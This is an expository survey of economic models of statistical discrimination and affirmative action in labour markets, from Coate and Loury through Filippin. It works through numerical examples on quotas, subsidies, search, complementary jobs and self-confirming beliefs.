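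This defence is weaker for promotion inside a firm, where staff invest with one employer in mind. Coate and Loury concede that such an employer, if he understood the mechanism, would try different standards to test his belief. They suggest that the stereotype could survive if he attributed B workers' results to lower innate ability. B workers really would be less qualified, so his records would fit this belief and he would see little reason to experiment. Cain's doubt that people would keep acting against their own interest therefore applies more strongly to a large employer who promotes from within than to a market of small employers.

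### Equal promotion rates

A government could break the equilibrium by requiring employers to treat equal scores equally. Both groups would then face the same incentives and invest at the same rate. But to enforce the rule, a regulator would have to see everything the employer sees. Coate and Loury give the example of an outsider trying to judge whether a university had applied the same standard in two tenure decisions. They therefore study a quota, which requires employers to promote the same proportion of each group.

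Suppose that B workers make up 20 percent of the workforce in the two-grade example, and that 70 percent of A workers invest, so 75 percent of them win promotion. To comply, the employer can promote fewer A workers or more B workers. In a workforce of 100, closing the gap by one percentage point takes either 0.8 fewer promotions of A workers who passed or 0.2 more promotions of B workers. The first option loses the employer 0.48, because each of those A promotions is worth 0.6 on average. The second loses at most 0.30, because each extra B promotion loses at most 1.5. The employer therefore lowers B's standard and leaves A's unchanged.

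Half of B workers can then end up investing. Of those who invest, 90 percent pass, and of those who don't, 40 percent pass, so 65 percent of the group pass and 35 percent fail. To promote 75 percent of the group, the employer promotes everyone who passed and two-sevenths of those who failed. A B worker now has a 93 percent chance of promotion after investing and a 57 percent chance otherwise. The gain from investing has fallen from 0.5 to 5/14, which is enough to induce exactly half the group to invest.

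Coate and Loury call this a patronising equilibrium. The employer thinks fewer B workers are qualified, so he lowers their standard to meet the quota. The lower standard gives them less reason to qualify, which keeps his belief accurate. The promotion rates are equal, but 84 percent of the promoted A workers are qualified, compared with 62 percent of the promoted B workers.

Another equilibrium under the quota has 70 percent of both groups investing and no special treatment, but the quota makes it unstable. If a share p of B workers invest, the employer must promote this fraction of those who fail:

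(0.35 − 0.5p) / (0.6 − 0.5p).

Each promotion of this kind reduces the incentive to invest, and the next share of investors is

0.175 / (0.6 − 0.5p).

This equals p only at 50 and 70 percent. Suppose the employer expects 69 percent. B's pass rate is then half a point below A's promotion rate, and since only about a quarter of B workers fail, the employer has to promote about 2 percent of those who fail to make up the difference. That lowers the share who invest from 70 to 68.6 percent. The shortfall has grown, so the employer must promote more of those who fail. The share falls to 68.1 percent, then 67.5, and after ten rounds it is 58 and still falling towards 50. Near 50 percent, each round shrinks the distance from 50 by about 30 percent, so the patronising equilibrium is stable.

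Before the quota, 70 percent was a stable outcome for B because a small change in the employer's belief did not change who was promoted. Under the quota, the employer must respond to every small shortfall, and each response makes the next shortfall larger.

Being patronised does not harm B workers in this example. Their average payoff after costs is 0.66, compared with 0.58 for A workers, because they win as many promotions and have lower qualification costs. Fang and Moro regard this as a weakness of the model, in which a quota can only benefit the group it favours because the wage is fixed. The employer is worse off, making just 0.04 on each B worker.

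### Temporary quotas and permanent ones

The quota is more attractive if no B workers invest at the start. If the employer believes B workers have at least a small chance of being qualified, he fills the quota first with those who passed. He must then promote about 58 percent of those who failed, which leaves enough incentive for 29 percent of B workers to invest. In the following rounds the share rises to 39 percent, then 43, and eventually approaches 50, where a permanent quota would hold it. If the government instead repeals the quota once the share is above 40 percent, the employer will keep promoting B workers who pass but stop promoting those who fail, and the share will climb to 70 percent, ending the discrimination.

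The starting assumption matters, however. An employer who was certain that no B worker had invested would expect to lose the same amount on each. He could therefore fill the quota by lottery, which would again give B workers no reason to invest.

Coate and Loury's own example has a gloomier outcome. The test has three grades: only qualified workers can pass, only unqualified workers can fail, and either kind can get an unclear result. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose half of qualified workers and 10 percent of unqualified workers get an unclear result. Promotion is worth 0.8 to a worker, and the costs of investing in qualifications are spread evenly from 0 to 1 across workers. The employer gains 1 from promoting a qualified worker and loses 5 from promoting an unqualified one, so he promotes workers with unclear results only if he thinks at least half their group has invested.

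If the employer gives a group the benefit of the doubt, 72 percent of its members invest, compared with 40 percent if he does not. Both beliefs are correct, and both outcomes are stable. If group A is at 72 percent, group B is at 40 percent, and B workers are 5 percent of the workforce, a quota requires the employer to raise B's promotion rate from 20 to about 75 percent. He then promotes 61 percent of the B workers who fail, even though failing proves that they are unqualified, and the share of B workers who invest drops to 28 percent. If the government later repeals the quota, B returns to 40 percent, so the quota would have to be permanent to preserve B's promotions.

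### When a quota is sure to work

A quota can fail only if two different standards lead to the same promotion rate. This happens in the two-grade example, where promoting one in seven of the workers who fail lowers the promotion rate from 75 to 74.3 percent, because so many workers stop investing that fewer pass. The rate rises again with further leniency and returns to 75 percent when the employer promotes two in seven. If leniency always raised the promotion rate, even after workers had responded to it, equal rates would require equal standards. Employers would then hold equal beliefs about the groups, and the government could repeal the quota without effect.

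By Coate and Loury's rule of thumb, a quota eliminates the stereotype if the test is fairly uninformative, or if the average worker would not gain from investing even under the best possible incentives. When costs are spread evenly upwards from zero, the quota eliminates it if an unqualified worker is less than twice as likely as a qualified one to get the lowest score, or if the largest possible gain from investing does not exceed the average cost. The two-grade example meets neither condition, because an unqualified worker is six times as likely to fail and the largest gain, 0.5, exceeds the average cost, 0.36.

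Coate and Loury warn in a footnote that equal beliefs are not always a good outcome. Suppose that costs in the two-grade example run from 0 to 1, so the average cost is 0.5 and the condition holds. Half of A workers invest, and no B workers do. Each A worker who passes is now worth only 0.23 to the employer. If B workers make up 20 percent of the workforce, the employer would lose more on the B promotions the quota requires than it would earn on the A promotions. It does best to promote nobody, and A workers stop investing too. If B workers make up only 10 percent, the employer complies by promoting more of them, and the share of B workers who invest rises to 50 percent, the same as for A workers.

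Preferences can also widen a skill gap that stereotypes did not cause. Suppose that investing in skill is harder for B workers, perhaps because they went to worse schools, and that both groups face lenient standards. A modest quota then lowers B's standard and raises A's. The gap in promotions narrows, but B workers invest less and A workers invest more. If both groups start with strict standards, the same policy narrows the gaps in both promotions and skill.

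Evidence on which outcome to expect is limited. In a laboratory test of the model, Kidd, Carlin and Pot (2008) easily reproduced most features of the equilibrium in which a quota removes the stereotype, but their subjects' behaviour diverged from the predicted patronising equilibrium. Patronising may therefore be less likely than the theory suggests, although an experiment with a few rounds and small stakes is weak evidence of how people choose their education. However, Craig and Fryer (2017), in *Complementary Bias*, found affirmative action much less effective when firms also have to invest. In their model, workers must guess whether a firm has made the investments they need to thrive, just as firms must guess whether workers have qualified. Pessimism on either side can then hold a group back, and a promotion rule directly addresses only one side's pessimism.

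### Paying workers or paying employers

Coate and Loury prefer instead to pay B workers a bonus for winning promotion. A regulator can observe promotions but not investment, so it can't pay for investment directly. The bonus raises B workers' gain from investing, whatever standard employers set. Employers still lower the standard for B workers, but only because more of them are qualified.

In the three-grade example, a bonus of 0.3 would make promotion worth 1.1 to a B worker. Even if employers still refused to promote workers with unclear results, 55 percent of B workers would invest, which is above the 50 percent at which employers begin to promote a group's workers with unclear results. Once employers did so, 99 percent of B workers would invest, more than in group A. The government could then phase out the bonus, and B would settle at 72 percent, level with A. With a bonus below 0.2,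 B's share would rise only a little and fall back when the payments stopped.

A subsidy to employers for each B worker they promote is riskier, because it works by lowering the standard. In the same example, a subsidy of 0.5 would succeed, since employers would accept unclear results from a group in which 40 percent had invested. But a subsidy above 5 would more than cover the loss on an unqualified worker, so employers would promote every B worker and no B worker would invest. The case for paying workers instead is that even an overgenerous bonus does not weaken their incentive to invest. Coate and Loury also show that no employer subsidy can remove the stereotype if A's standard is already so lenient that a stricter one would lead more A workers to invest.

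The argument fails in the case where B workers are worst off, when employers promote none of them, as in the two-grade example. A bonus for promotion is then worthless, because no B worker expects to receive it. If an employer thinks all B workers are unqualified, a subsidy below 1.5 would not persuade him to promote any of them, and a subsidy above 1.5 would persuade him to promote all of them regardless of their results. Coate and Loury conclude that a quota seems to be the only way to make progress in this situation.

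Other designs make help conditional or gradual to avoid patronising. Fang and Moro describe a 1999 proposal by Chung, in which B workers can buy unemployment insurance when they decide whether to invest. The insurance is worth buying only for workers who expect employers to be very reluctant to hire. If enough workers buy it, the government starts to subsidise B's employment. The subsidy therefore appears only when workers expect unduly strict standards, and employers never have a reason to promote unqualified B workers. In a second 1993 paper, Coate and Loury added employers who dislike B workers and found that a gradually rising target may be more likely than immediate equality to remove the disparity.

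### A theory that is hard to test

Lang and Lehmann (2012), in *Racial Discrimination in the Labor Market*, complained that models of rational stereotypes had little empirical content at that stage. In the two-grade example, for instance, the same costs and the same test are consistent with 70 percent of a group investing or with none, so almost any gap between two groups could fit. Employers also can't see the investment, and researchers usually can't either.

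The economist Derek Neal found that schooling and test scores raised Black workers' wages more than white workers' wages, which seemed to contradict the theory's claim that Black workers had less incentive to acquire skills. Fang and Moro reply that the theory concerns unrecorded investment, such as how hard a person studies, and doesn't directly predict how much a recorded year of school raises wages. The reply is fair, but it also shows that the theory is compatible with a wide range of evidence.

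The model is easier to test in careers with several stages. In 2007 Roland Fryer added a later promotion to Coate and Loury's three-grade model. An employer with a low opinion of B workers hires them only if they pass outright, but hires A workers even if their results are unclear. In the example above, all the B workers he hires would be qualified, compared with 96 percent of the A workers. Hired B workers may therefore do better than hired A workers at the promotion stage. Fryer calls this "belief flipping". It need not occur if the employer keeps B workers out because he dislikes them, rather than because of his beliefs about them.

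### Groups on separate islands

Each group's outcome is independent of the other's, as in the simplified version of Arrow's model. The employer has no fixed number of good jobs to fill, and a promoted worker is worth the same to him however many others he promotes. Fang and Moro remark that the two groups could therefore live on separate islands. Only a quota connects the groups, by making the standard for each depend on the other.

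B workers and employers lose from this discrimination and A workers gain nothing, so nobody in the model has a motive to defend it. This is hard to reconcile with the long history of white and male workers who fought to keep others out of good jobs. The result also depends on the assumption that good jobs are unlimited. Later models link the groups, so that one can gain when the other holds back.

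## Models in which one group gains from the other's low effort, 1995–2004

Several models after Coate and Loury's put both groups in one market, where they compete for the same vacancies or the value of one group's work depends on the other's. When more B workers become skilled, A workers can then end up worse off, which gives them a reason to oppose reform.

### Employers who search in only one group

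*Endogenous Inequality in Integrated Labor Markets with Two-Sided Search* (Mailath, Samuelson and Shaked, 1998 working paper, published in 2000) drops the imperfect test. Employers see at once whether a worker is skilled, but they have to find workers first. Workers decide whether to train when they enter the market. Skilled workers without a job and firms with a vacancy then search for each other. When a worker and a firm meet, they bargain over pay, and each side does better if it has less to lose by walking away.

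A firm can search in both groups or in only one. The model has exactly one impartial equilibrium, in which every firm searches in both groups and the groups fare equally. If every firm searches only among A workers, B workers find jobs only through their own search. They wait longer and accept lower pay, because refusing an offer would mean another long wait. Fewer of them train, which gives firms a reason to keep searching only among A workers.

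Jobs end when the worker leaves the market or the firm closes. If each happens at a rate of δ a year, unemployment among a group's skilled workers settles at

u = 2δ / (2δ + rate of finding a job).

Let v be the share of firms with a vacancy, and let s_w and s_f measure how intensively workers and firms search. If the two groups are equal in size and firms search in both, every worker finds a job at rate v(s_w + s_f). If firms search only among A workers, the rate is v(s_w + 2s_f) for A workers and v × s_w for B workers.

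As an invented example, suppose a match produces 1 a year, the interest rate and δ are both 5 percent, and both search intensities are 0.48. Training costs, including the value of the unskilled work a worker gives up, range from 5 to 6 and are distributed evenly over that range in each group.

| | Firms search in both groups | Firms search only among A |
|---|---|---|
| Share who train, A / B | 58% / 58% | 100% / 0% |
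| Jobs found per year of search, A / B | 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.80 / 0.27 |
| Unemployment if skilled, A / B | 17% / 17% | 11% / 27% |
| Lifetime value of skill, A / B | 5.6 / 5.6 | 6.8 / 4.4 |
| Value of a firm with a vacancy | 1.05 | 0.68 |

In the right-hand column, skill is worth more than its cost to every A worker and less than its cost to every B worker. A workers gain and B workers lose. Firms also lose in this example, because fewer people train overall and those who do can demand higher pay. But no single firm would gain by searching among B workers, because none of them is skilled.

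In less extreme cases, some B workers train. A firm that happens to meet one hires them and makes more profit than it would on an A worker, because the B worker accepts a lower wage. Firms still don't look for trained B workers because there are too few of them. They can remain too few despite B's higher unemployment rate only if training decisions respond strongly to job prospects. Cain's objection that employers could cheaply test workers doesn't apply here, because these employers can already tell whether a worker is skilled when they meet.

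Mailath and colleagues could not prove that A workers always gain and B workers always lose, but their extensive numerical checks supported this. They also found cases in which nobody would train if firms searched impartially, so a skilled labour market could exist only with one-sided search.

A law requiring equal pay can make matters worse in this model. Low pay is the only thing that makes skilled B workers attractive to search for, and the law removes it while they remain scarce. Requiring firms to search in both groups is more promising. This eliminates the discriminatory equilibrium, and once as many B workers as A workers train, firms have no reason to go back to searching only among A workers. Such a rule is hard to enforce because a regulator can't easily distinguish a sincere search from a token one, especially if, as Mailath and colleagues suggest, one-sided search usually means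 relying on personal contacts. Helping B workers find vacancies themselves can also eliminate this equilibrium. Under either policy, A workers lose part of their advantage.

### Two jobs that need each other

Moro and Norman (2004), in *A general equilibrium model of statistical discrimination*, kept Coate and Loury's investment decision and imperfect test, but linked the groups through production. In their model, firms need workers in two jobs, a complex one that only qualified workers can do and a simple one that anyone can do. Adding workers to either job raises the value of an extra worker in the other. Wages are no longer fixed, because firms compete for workers and pay each one according to the output they expect from that worker.

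In their numerical example, output is √(C × S), where C is the number of qualified workers in the complex job and S is the number of workers in the simple job. Pay is then

- simple job: ½√(C/S)
- complex job: q × ½√(S/C),

where q is the chance that a worker with that score, from that group, is qualified.

When more A workers invest, C rises relative to S, so pay rises in the simple job and falls in the complex one. This makes investing less worthwhile for everybody. But employers also think better of A workers, so q rises for them at every score. Only the pay change affects B workers, so their incentive to invest falls. If employers could see who had invested, q would be 1 for every qualified worker, and changes in pay would affect both groups' incentives equally. The discrimination therefore depends on both the imperfect test and the link between the jobs.

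The two groups in the example are the same size. A qualified worker gets a high score two-thirds of the time and an unqualified worker one-third of the time. Workers' costs of investing are spread evenly from −0.02 to 0.18, so a tenth of workers would invest even without a reward.

| | Impartial equilibrium | Discriminatory: A | Discriminatory: B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share who invest | 27% | 55% | 10% |
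| Pay with a high score | 0.380 | 0.576 | 0.307 |
| Pay with a low score | 0.279 | 0.307 | 0.307 |
| Average payoff after costs | 0.320 | 0.427 | 0.308 |

In the discriminatory equilibrium, an A worker with a high score has a 71 percent chance of being qualified and earns 0.576 in the complex job. A B worker with the same score has only an 18 percent chance and would produce 0.148 there, less than the 0.307 that anyone produces in the simple job. Firms therefore put every B worker in the simple job, and the only B workers who invest are the tenth who would do so without a reward. Moro and Norman print 0.416 for A's payoff, but their wages and costs imply 0.427.

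Moro and Norman define discrimination by the groups' different rates of investment, but the groups' jobs and pay at a given score differ too. The example has only one impartial equilibrium, so the B workers' bad outcome would not exist if they lived alone. They also cannot escape it by acting together. Suppose they agreed to invest at the impartial rate of 27 percent while A workers stayed at 55 percent. Firms would move high-scoring B workers into the complex job only until those workers were worth the same in both jobs. B workers would still earn nothing extra by investing, so the agreement would collapse. In Arrow's model, a large enough joint effort by B workers would have succeeded, but here A workers would also have to invest less.

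The impartial equilibrium is also unstable. Suppose employers overestimate the share of A workers who invest by one percentage point and underestimate the share of B workers who invest by one point. The actual shares then differ by almost 4 points. If employers expect each group to repeat its last result, the gap grows to 7, 13 and then 24 points, and soon no B worker gets the complex job. The group labels cause this instability, because without them a small error about the whole workforce would die out.

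### Who would defend the discriminatory equilibrium

Moro and Norman prove that if there is only one impartial equilibrium, the group that invests more is better off on average in any discriminatory equilibrium than in the impartial one. In the example, every A worker gains. B workers can gain or lose, because they lose access to the better job but may earn more in the simple one. In the example, they lose slightly. If the costs of investing run from 0.03 to 0.23 instead, nobody invests in the impartial equilibrium and the economy produces nothing. A discriminatory equilibrium in which 39 percent of A workers invest is better for both groups.

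The favoured group has the strongest motive when it is small. In the example, if A workers make up 21 percent of the workforce rather than half, and all B workers remain in the simple job, an A worker's average payoff rises to about 0.76 and a B worker's falls to about 0.21. Below roughly that size, market forces alone no longer keep B workers out of the complex job, because qualified workers become so scarce there that firms will take even an 18 percent chance of finding one. Firms then start to give the job to high-scoring B workers, which gives B workers a reason to invest, and the discriminatory equilibrium breaks down.

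A small ruling group can prevent this by forbidding firms to hire B workers for the better job, as South Africa did under apartheid. On this account, such laws are needed exactly where they benefit the rulers most. Mailath and colleagues likewise found that one-sided search is easier to sustain when firms search in the larger group. Models with separate islands can't explain laws that bar B workers from the better job.

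Reform therefore meets opposition even without prejudice or error, because the government has to make A workers worse off to bring B workers level. Moro and Norman (1999), in *Affirmative Action in a Competitive Economy*, showed that even under an employment quota, unequal treatment can persist in equilibrium when wages adjust.

### When unequal investment raises output

In the numerical example, A workers gain about nine times as much as B workers lose, so total income after investment costs is higher under discrimination. Norman (2003), in *Statistical Discrimination and Efficiency*, found that a government that cared only about this total might choose discrimination. Employers with an imperfect test put some qualified workers in simple jobs and some unqualified workers in complex ones. If one group invests much more than the other, a worker's group gives employers information that the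 test does not, and they make fewer of these mistakes. But investment becomes more expensive, because A workers with high costs invest while B workers with lower costs do not.

In the same example, 32 percent of all workers invest in the discriminatory equilibrium. If they come equally from both groups, 49 percent of the workers in the complex job are qualified and output per worker is 0.347. If instead 55 percent of A workers and 10 percent of B workers invest, 60 percent of those in the complex job are qualified and output per worker rises to 0.377. Investment costs per worker also rise, from 0.004 to 0.009, but that increase is much smaller than the gain in output.

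A more accurate test would leave fewer mistakes for the label to correct. The result also depends on the two jobs being complementary. Moro and Norman show that if each job's value doesn't depend on how many people do the other, the impartial equilibrium with the most investment is better for everyone than any other equilibrium.

However, a higher total is a weak defence of discrimination. Workers in group A could compensate those in group B and still be better off, but the market doesn't make them do so. A higher total also doesn't justify the same group holding the better jobs in every generation.

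### Holding out for a better job

Gu and Norman (2020), in *A Search Model of Statistical Discrimination*, later showed that discrimination can arise even when the groups don't differ in skill. They were responding partly to evidence that Black workers have strong incentives to acquire skills, and to the fact that women now get more education than men. In their model, the same fixed share of men and women is qualified. Some firms offer good jobs and screen applicants with an imperfect test, while others offer poor jobs to anyone. Unqualified workers accept any job they are offered. Qualified workers choose either to accept a poor job or to stay unemployed and hope for a good one.

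If qualified women accept poor jobs, they leave the pool of unemployed, and the women who remain are less likely to be qualified. Firms with good jobs then set women a higher standard. That makes holding out for a good job less worthwhile for women, so they go on accepting poor ones. When qualified men hold out, unemployed men are more likely to be qualified. The two groups affect each other because they meet the same firms. Men's holding out makes it more profitable to offer good jobs, and in equilibrium women's readiness to take poor jobs keeps the firms that offer them in business.

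Gu and Norman prove that such equilibria exist for some group sizes and don't depend on there being several impartial equilibria. But their numerical example is invalid, because its parameters would require qualified women to accept poor jobs with a probability of about 1.85. Another of their examples, which has three impartial equilibria, does produce a discriminatory equilibrium when its parameters are applied to two groups of equal size. In that equilibrium, qualified women accept every poor job and qualified men turn down about 8 percent of them. Qualified people make up 24.1 percent of unemployed men and 23.0 percent of unemployed women, and firms with good jobs hire 42 percent of the qualified men they meet and 41 percent of the qualified women.

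The gap is tiny, and qualified men gain nothing from it. They are indifferent between taking a poor job and waiting, just as all qualified workers are in the nearest impartial equilibrium, so they are equally well off in both equilibria. Qualified women are slightly worse off. Men do gain in the equilibria of the general proof, where they strictly prefer to wait.

A quota works better in this model than in the Coate–Loury model. If firms must fill good jobs with men and women in equal proportion, they have to lower the standard for whichever group has fewer qualified people among its unemployed. Since skill is fixed, the lower standard can't discourage training. It also gives qualified women more reason to refuse poor jobs, which removes the difference between the groups. Gu and Norman conclude that only impartial equilibria remain under the quota, though they do not work out how the market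 would reach one.

### Unequal rewards for equal work

An employer may also deliberately treat identical workers differently, even if they all work equally hard. Winter (2004), in *Incentives and Discrimination*, studied an employer who wants the whole team to work in every equilibrium.

Suppose two workers share a project. Working costs each of them c. The project succeeds for certain if both work, with probability a if only one works, and with probability a² if neither does, where a is between 0 and 1. The employer sees only whether the project succeeds, and promises each worker a reward if it does.

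A worker who expects the other to work will also work if the reward is at least c/(1 − a). A worker who expects the other to shirk needs a larger reward, at least c/(a − a²), because effort achieves less alone. With a = 1/2, the two amounts are 2c and 4c.

If the employer offers each worker 3c, there is one equilibrium in which both work and another in which both shirk. To rule out shirking, the employer must give at least one worker a reason to work whatever the other does, which takes 4c. The other worker then knows that their partner will work, and needs only 2c. (Strictly, each reward must be slightly higher, to break ties.) The cheapest scheme that guarantees effort therefore costs 6c and pays one of two identical workers twice as much as the other. Guaranteeing effort with equal rewards would cost 8c.

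This depends on each worker's effort being more valuable when the other works. Suppose instead that the chance of success is 20 percent if neither works, 70 percent if one does and 100 percent if both do. A worker then needs a reward of 2c if the other shirks and 3.3c if the other works. Paying both 3.3c guarantees effort, and the employer has no reason to pay them differently. Winter found that the best scheme gives every team member a different reward exactly when there are increasing returns, meaning that each additional worker's effort raises the chance of success by more than the previous worker's did.

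The mathematics does not determine which worker gets 4c. The employer could choose by coin toss, seniority or group label, and Winter showed that negligible differences between workers can lead to large differences in reward. If the employer chooses by group label, the result is discrimination in Cain's sense of unequal pay for equal productivity. It is not self-fulfilling in Arrow's sense, because both workers make the same effort and no belief about either group needs to come true.

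Who gains from the unequal scheme depends on what it is compared with. Compared with paying both workers 4c, it saves the employer 2c at the expense of the lower-paid worker and leaves the better-paid worker no worse off. Compared with paying both 2c and hoping that they work, it costs the employer 2c more, all of which goes to the better-paid worker. The employer would therefore resist an equal-pay law if it led him to raise the lower reward, and the better-paid worker would resist it if it led the employer to cut the higher one.

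Employers can also gain from inequality when workers compete for promotion. Mialon and Yoo (2017), in *Incentives for discrimination*, studied employers with a limited number of positions and noisy information about candidates. By drawing finalists mainly from the majority, an employer can raise the expected quality of majority workers and reduce the risk of choosing badly. Prummer and Nava (2021), in *Discrimination in Promotion*, found that an employer may profit by making some workers value a promotion more than others do. This weakens competition between them, but it also helps the employer tell how much each one wants the job and so get more effort for the same prize. Unlike Coate and Loury's employers, the employers in these two models have a reason to preserve the inequality, and they also set the promotion rules.

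## When workers' own expectations are enough, 2002–2009

In the models so far, B workers who hold back are right about their prospects, because the employer does set them a higher standard or look for staff elsewhere. In the early 2000s a few researchers asked whether workers' mistaken beliefs could persist and, by themselves, keep the groups unequal even after employers had stopped treating them differently.

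### Beliefs handed down in families

In *Bayesian Learning and Gender Segregation*, Breen and García-Peñalosa (2002) try to explain why men and women still tend to work in different occupations. Workers in their model don't know how much success in an occupation depends on effort and how much on fixed traits such as sex. As Filippin describes the model, a man starts with his father's belief and a woman with her mother's. They choose how much education to get and how much effort to make, update the belief by Bayes' rule based on what happens to them, and pass it on to a son or daughter. Only workers who choose the demanding route learn anything, so the belief stops changing in a family that no longer chooses it.

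Suppose, with invented numbers, that people of a given sex who put effort into a demanding occupation succeed either 60 percent of the time or only 20 percent, and nobody knows which. Men and women both start out believing there is a 30 percent chance that their rate is the higher one, so they expect to succeed 32 percent of the time. Success is worth 100, which makes the expected payoff from trying 32. Men at first like the work more, so the burden of effort is 25 for them and 35 for women. Men therefore try and women don't. The success rate is actually 60 percent for both sexes. A man who succeeds passes on to his son a 56 percent belief in the higher rate, while women go on passing down 30 percent.

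If men's taste for the work then falls until the disutility of effort is 35 for everyone, the sons of successful men keep trying because they expect to succeed 42 percent of the time. Women still expect to succeed only 32 percent of the time and don't try, although a woman who tried would gain 25 on average. Men and women now have the same tastes and abilities, but they choose different careers because their grandparents had different tastes. The share of men who keep trying is 60 percent if tastes converge after one generation and 84 percent if they converge after two. Breen and García-Peñalosa likewise found that the way preferences change affects the degree of segregation, which may be one reason it varies between countries.

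The weak point is the assumption that a daughter learns only from her mother. Women can also learn from their neighbours, as they do in Fogli and Veldkamp's *Nature or Nurture?* (2007). In their model, each generation updates its parents' beliefs about how a mother's job affects her children by watching the children of employed women. Beliefs change slowly while few mothers work and faster once more do, which Fogli and Veldkamp use to explain the S-shaped rise in mothers' employment after the Second World War. This suggests that a false belief may not last if it depends on people learning only from their own family.

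### Filippin's promotion game

Filippin's 2003 model removes that weakness by letting every worker see the results for the whole labour market. Each round of the game brings together one employer, one A worker from the majority and one B worker from the minority, all drawn at random from large populations. It has three steps:

1. Both workers choose how hard to work. Output equals effort, and each worker earns what he or she produces.
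2. The employer sees both outputs and promotes exactly one of the two.
3. Both workers choose effort again, one of them now in the better job.

In the first period, a worker's disutility from effort e is e². In the second, it is θe² in the old job and θe²/K in the better one, where K is greater than 1 and θ is 1 for keen workers and K for less keen ones. Promotion is attractive because it makes work less of a burden. Workers know only their own θ, and both groups have the same proportion of keen workers.

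Since pay equals effort, a worker's best effort level in the second period is K/(2θ) after a promotion and 1/(2θ) without one. Filippin allows only the three effort levels that these formulas produce: low, 1/(2K); intermediate, 1/2; and high, K/2. The second period is then worth K/(4θ) to a worker who is promoted and 1/(4θ) to one who isn't.

Employers earn a fixed percentage of whatever their workers produce. An unbiased employer wants to promote whoever will produce more in the better job. A biased employer dislikes promoting B workers so much that the A worker gets the job regardless of output. Workers can't tell which kind of employer they have. Filippin assumes that unbiased employers promote the worker with the higher output and toss a coin if there is a tie.

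### Who works hard

With no promotion at stake, the best first-period effort is intermediate, which gives a payoff of 1/4. High effort gives K/2 − K²/4, which is lower by (K − 1)²/4. That loss is the cost of competing. Winning is worth (K − 1)/4 to a keen worker. If Δ is the amount by which high effort raises the chance of promotion, a keen worker competes when

Δ × (K − 1)/4 > (K − 1)²/4, which simplifies to Δ > K − 1.

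A less keen worker values promotion only 1/K as much, so the condition becomes Δ > K(K − 1). Low effort never makes sense in the first period, because it reduces the payoff and can't improve anyone's chances of promotion.

With an unbiased employer, high effort raises a worker's chance of promotion from 1/2 to 1 if the rival makes intermediate effort, and from 0 to 1/2 if the rival makes high effort. With a biased employer, high effort doesn't change the outcome, since A is sure to win and B is sure to lose. If u is the share of employers who are unbiased, high effort raises the chance of promotion by Δ = u/2 for both A and B.

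When both groups know u, real bias therefore reduces their incentives equally, just as a head start does in the standard tournament. The two groups work equally hard, and A workers receive a share 1 − u/2 of the promotions.

The efforts separate when the groups disagree about u. Suppose A workers know the true figure and B workers believe a lower one, v. Every A worker then works hard and every B worker holds back if

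K(K − 1) < u/2 and v/2 < K − 1.

When K = 1.2, high effort is 0.6 and intermediate effort is 0.5. Competing reduces a worker's first-period payoff by 0.01, and promotion is worth 0.05 to a keen worker and 0.042 to a less keen one. The first condition requires that more than 48 percent of employers be unbiased, and the second requires that B workers believe the share is below 40 percent. If both hold, A workers always produce more than B workers, so even unbiased employers promote only A workers. In the table, every employer is unbiased.

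| K = 1.2, no biased employers | B workers know this | B workers think fewer than 40% are unbiased |
|---|---|---|
| First-period effort, A / B | 0.6 / 0.6 | 0.6 / 0.5 |
| Chance of promotion, A / B | 50% / 50% | 100% / 0% |
| Keen worker's payoff, A / B | 0.515 / 0.515 | 0.540 / 0.500 |
| Less keen worker's payoff, A / B | 0.469 / 0.469 | 0.490 / 0.458 |
| First-period output of the pair | 1.2 | 1.1 |

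Because of the mistake, B workers miss out on promotions and employers lose a twelfth of first-period output, while only A workers gain. The equilibrium is impartial because promotion depends on output alone, but its outcome is as unequal as it could be. A court that examined any single promotion would find that the better performer got the job.

Filippin attributes the complete exclusion of B workers to his simple assumptions. With more than two types of worker, some B workers can win promotion in equilibrium, though fewer than if their beliefs were correct.

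### Why nobody finds out

The right-hand column is a self-confirming equilibrium, in which everyone does the best they can given their beliefs, which may be wrong but fit everything they observe. Drew Fudenberg and David Levine introduced the concept under that name in 1993. In his doctoral thesis, Filippin extended it to cases where players also see the results of games they didn't play. Everyone then has the same information, so the false belief can't be blamed on some workers seeing less than others.

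Suppose a B worker thinks 80 percent of employers are biased. She expects the biased employers to promote A out of dislike for B workers, and the other 20 percent to promote A because A produced more. She therefore predicts that no B worker will be promoted, which matches the published figures. A worker who thought all employers were unbiased would make the same prediction. The figures can't show which belief is correct because no B workers worked hard.

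Filippin offers some survey evidence that people interpret the same figures differently. In data he analysed with Andrea Ichino, men and women expected very similar gender wage gaps, but men were more likely to attribute the gap to actual differences between men and women, and women were more likely to attribute it to employers' tastes.

A B worker could test her belief by working hard once. If she thinks 20 percent of employers are unbiased, she gives herself a 10 percent chance of promotion. At K = 1.2, that chance is worth 0.005 to a keen worker, less than the 0.01 she loses by making the effort, so the test doesn't seem worthwhile. But if all employers are in fact unbiased, her true chance is 50 percent and her net gain would be 0.015. Filippin's B workers could therefore each escape this outcome individually if they knew the truth, whereas in Arrow's model and in Coate and Loury's, a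 B worker who invests alone loses by it.

Filippin argues that no worker has an incentive to experiment, because one person's result carries almost no information compared with market-wide statistics, and each would rather let others experiment. This step is weak because the statistics include no hard-working B workers, so a single trial would be the only evidence of their chances of promotion. If a hundred B workers worked hard, about fifty would be promoted, where they had expected ten. A worker with a long career ahead could use what they learned many times, and might well accept a small expected loss to learn it.

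Filippin's argument is stronger where testing an expectation takes years of evening study or a move to another city, and where being refused promotion can always have some other cause. Still, in Filippin's laboratory experiment the effect appeared at first but faded as players learned the truth. A simulation study, *Agent based models of the cultural evolution of occupational gender*, also suggests that testing matters. Its simulated workers sorted themselves into different roles merely because they all believed the sexes might differ in innate competence, and the segregation disappeared when the researchers forced them to spend longer trying out roles.

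### Trial periods and quotas

A trial period of the kind Cain proposed has no effect here, since the employers have no false beliefs for it to correct. The first period of the game is already a long trial, after which the employer sees that A has produced more and promotes A.

A quota changes who wins promotion, but it can weaken the incentive to work. Because each employer has only one worker from each group, Filippin models a quota as a lottery. With probability q the employer must promote B, and otherwise it chooses freely. Effort affects promotion only when the employer chooses freely, so the incentive Δ shrinks to (1 − q)u/2 for A workers and (1 − q)v/2 for B workers. Suppose half of employers are biased and everybody knows it. At K = 1.2, Δ is 0.25 and both groups work hard. A quota with q = 0.3 cuts Δ to 0.175, and both groups stop working hard.

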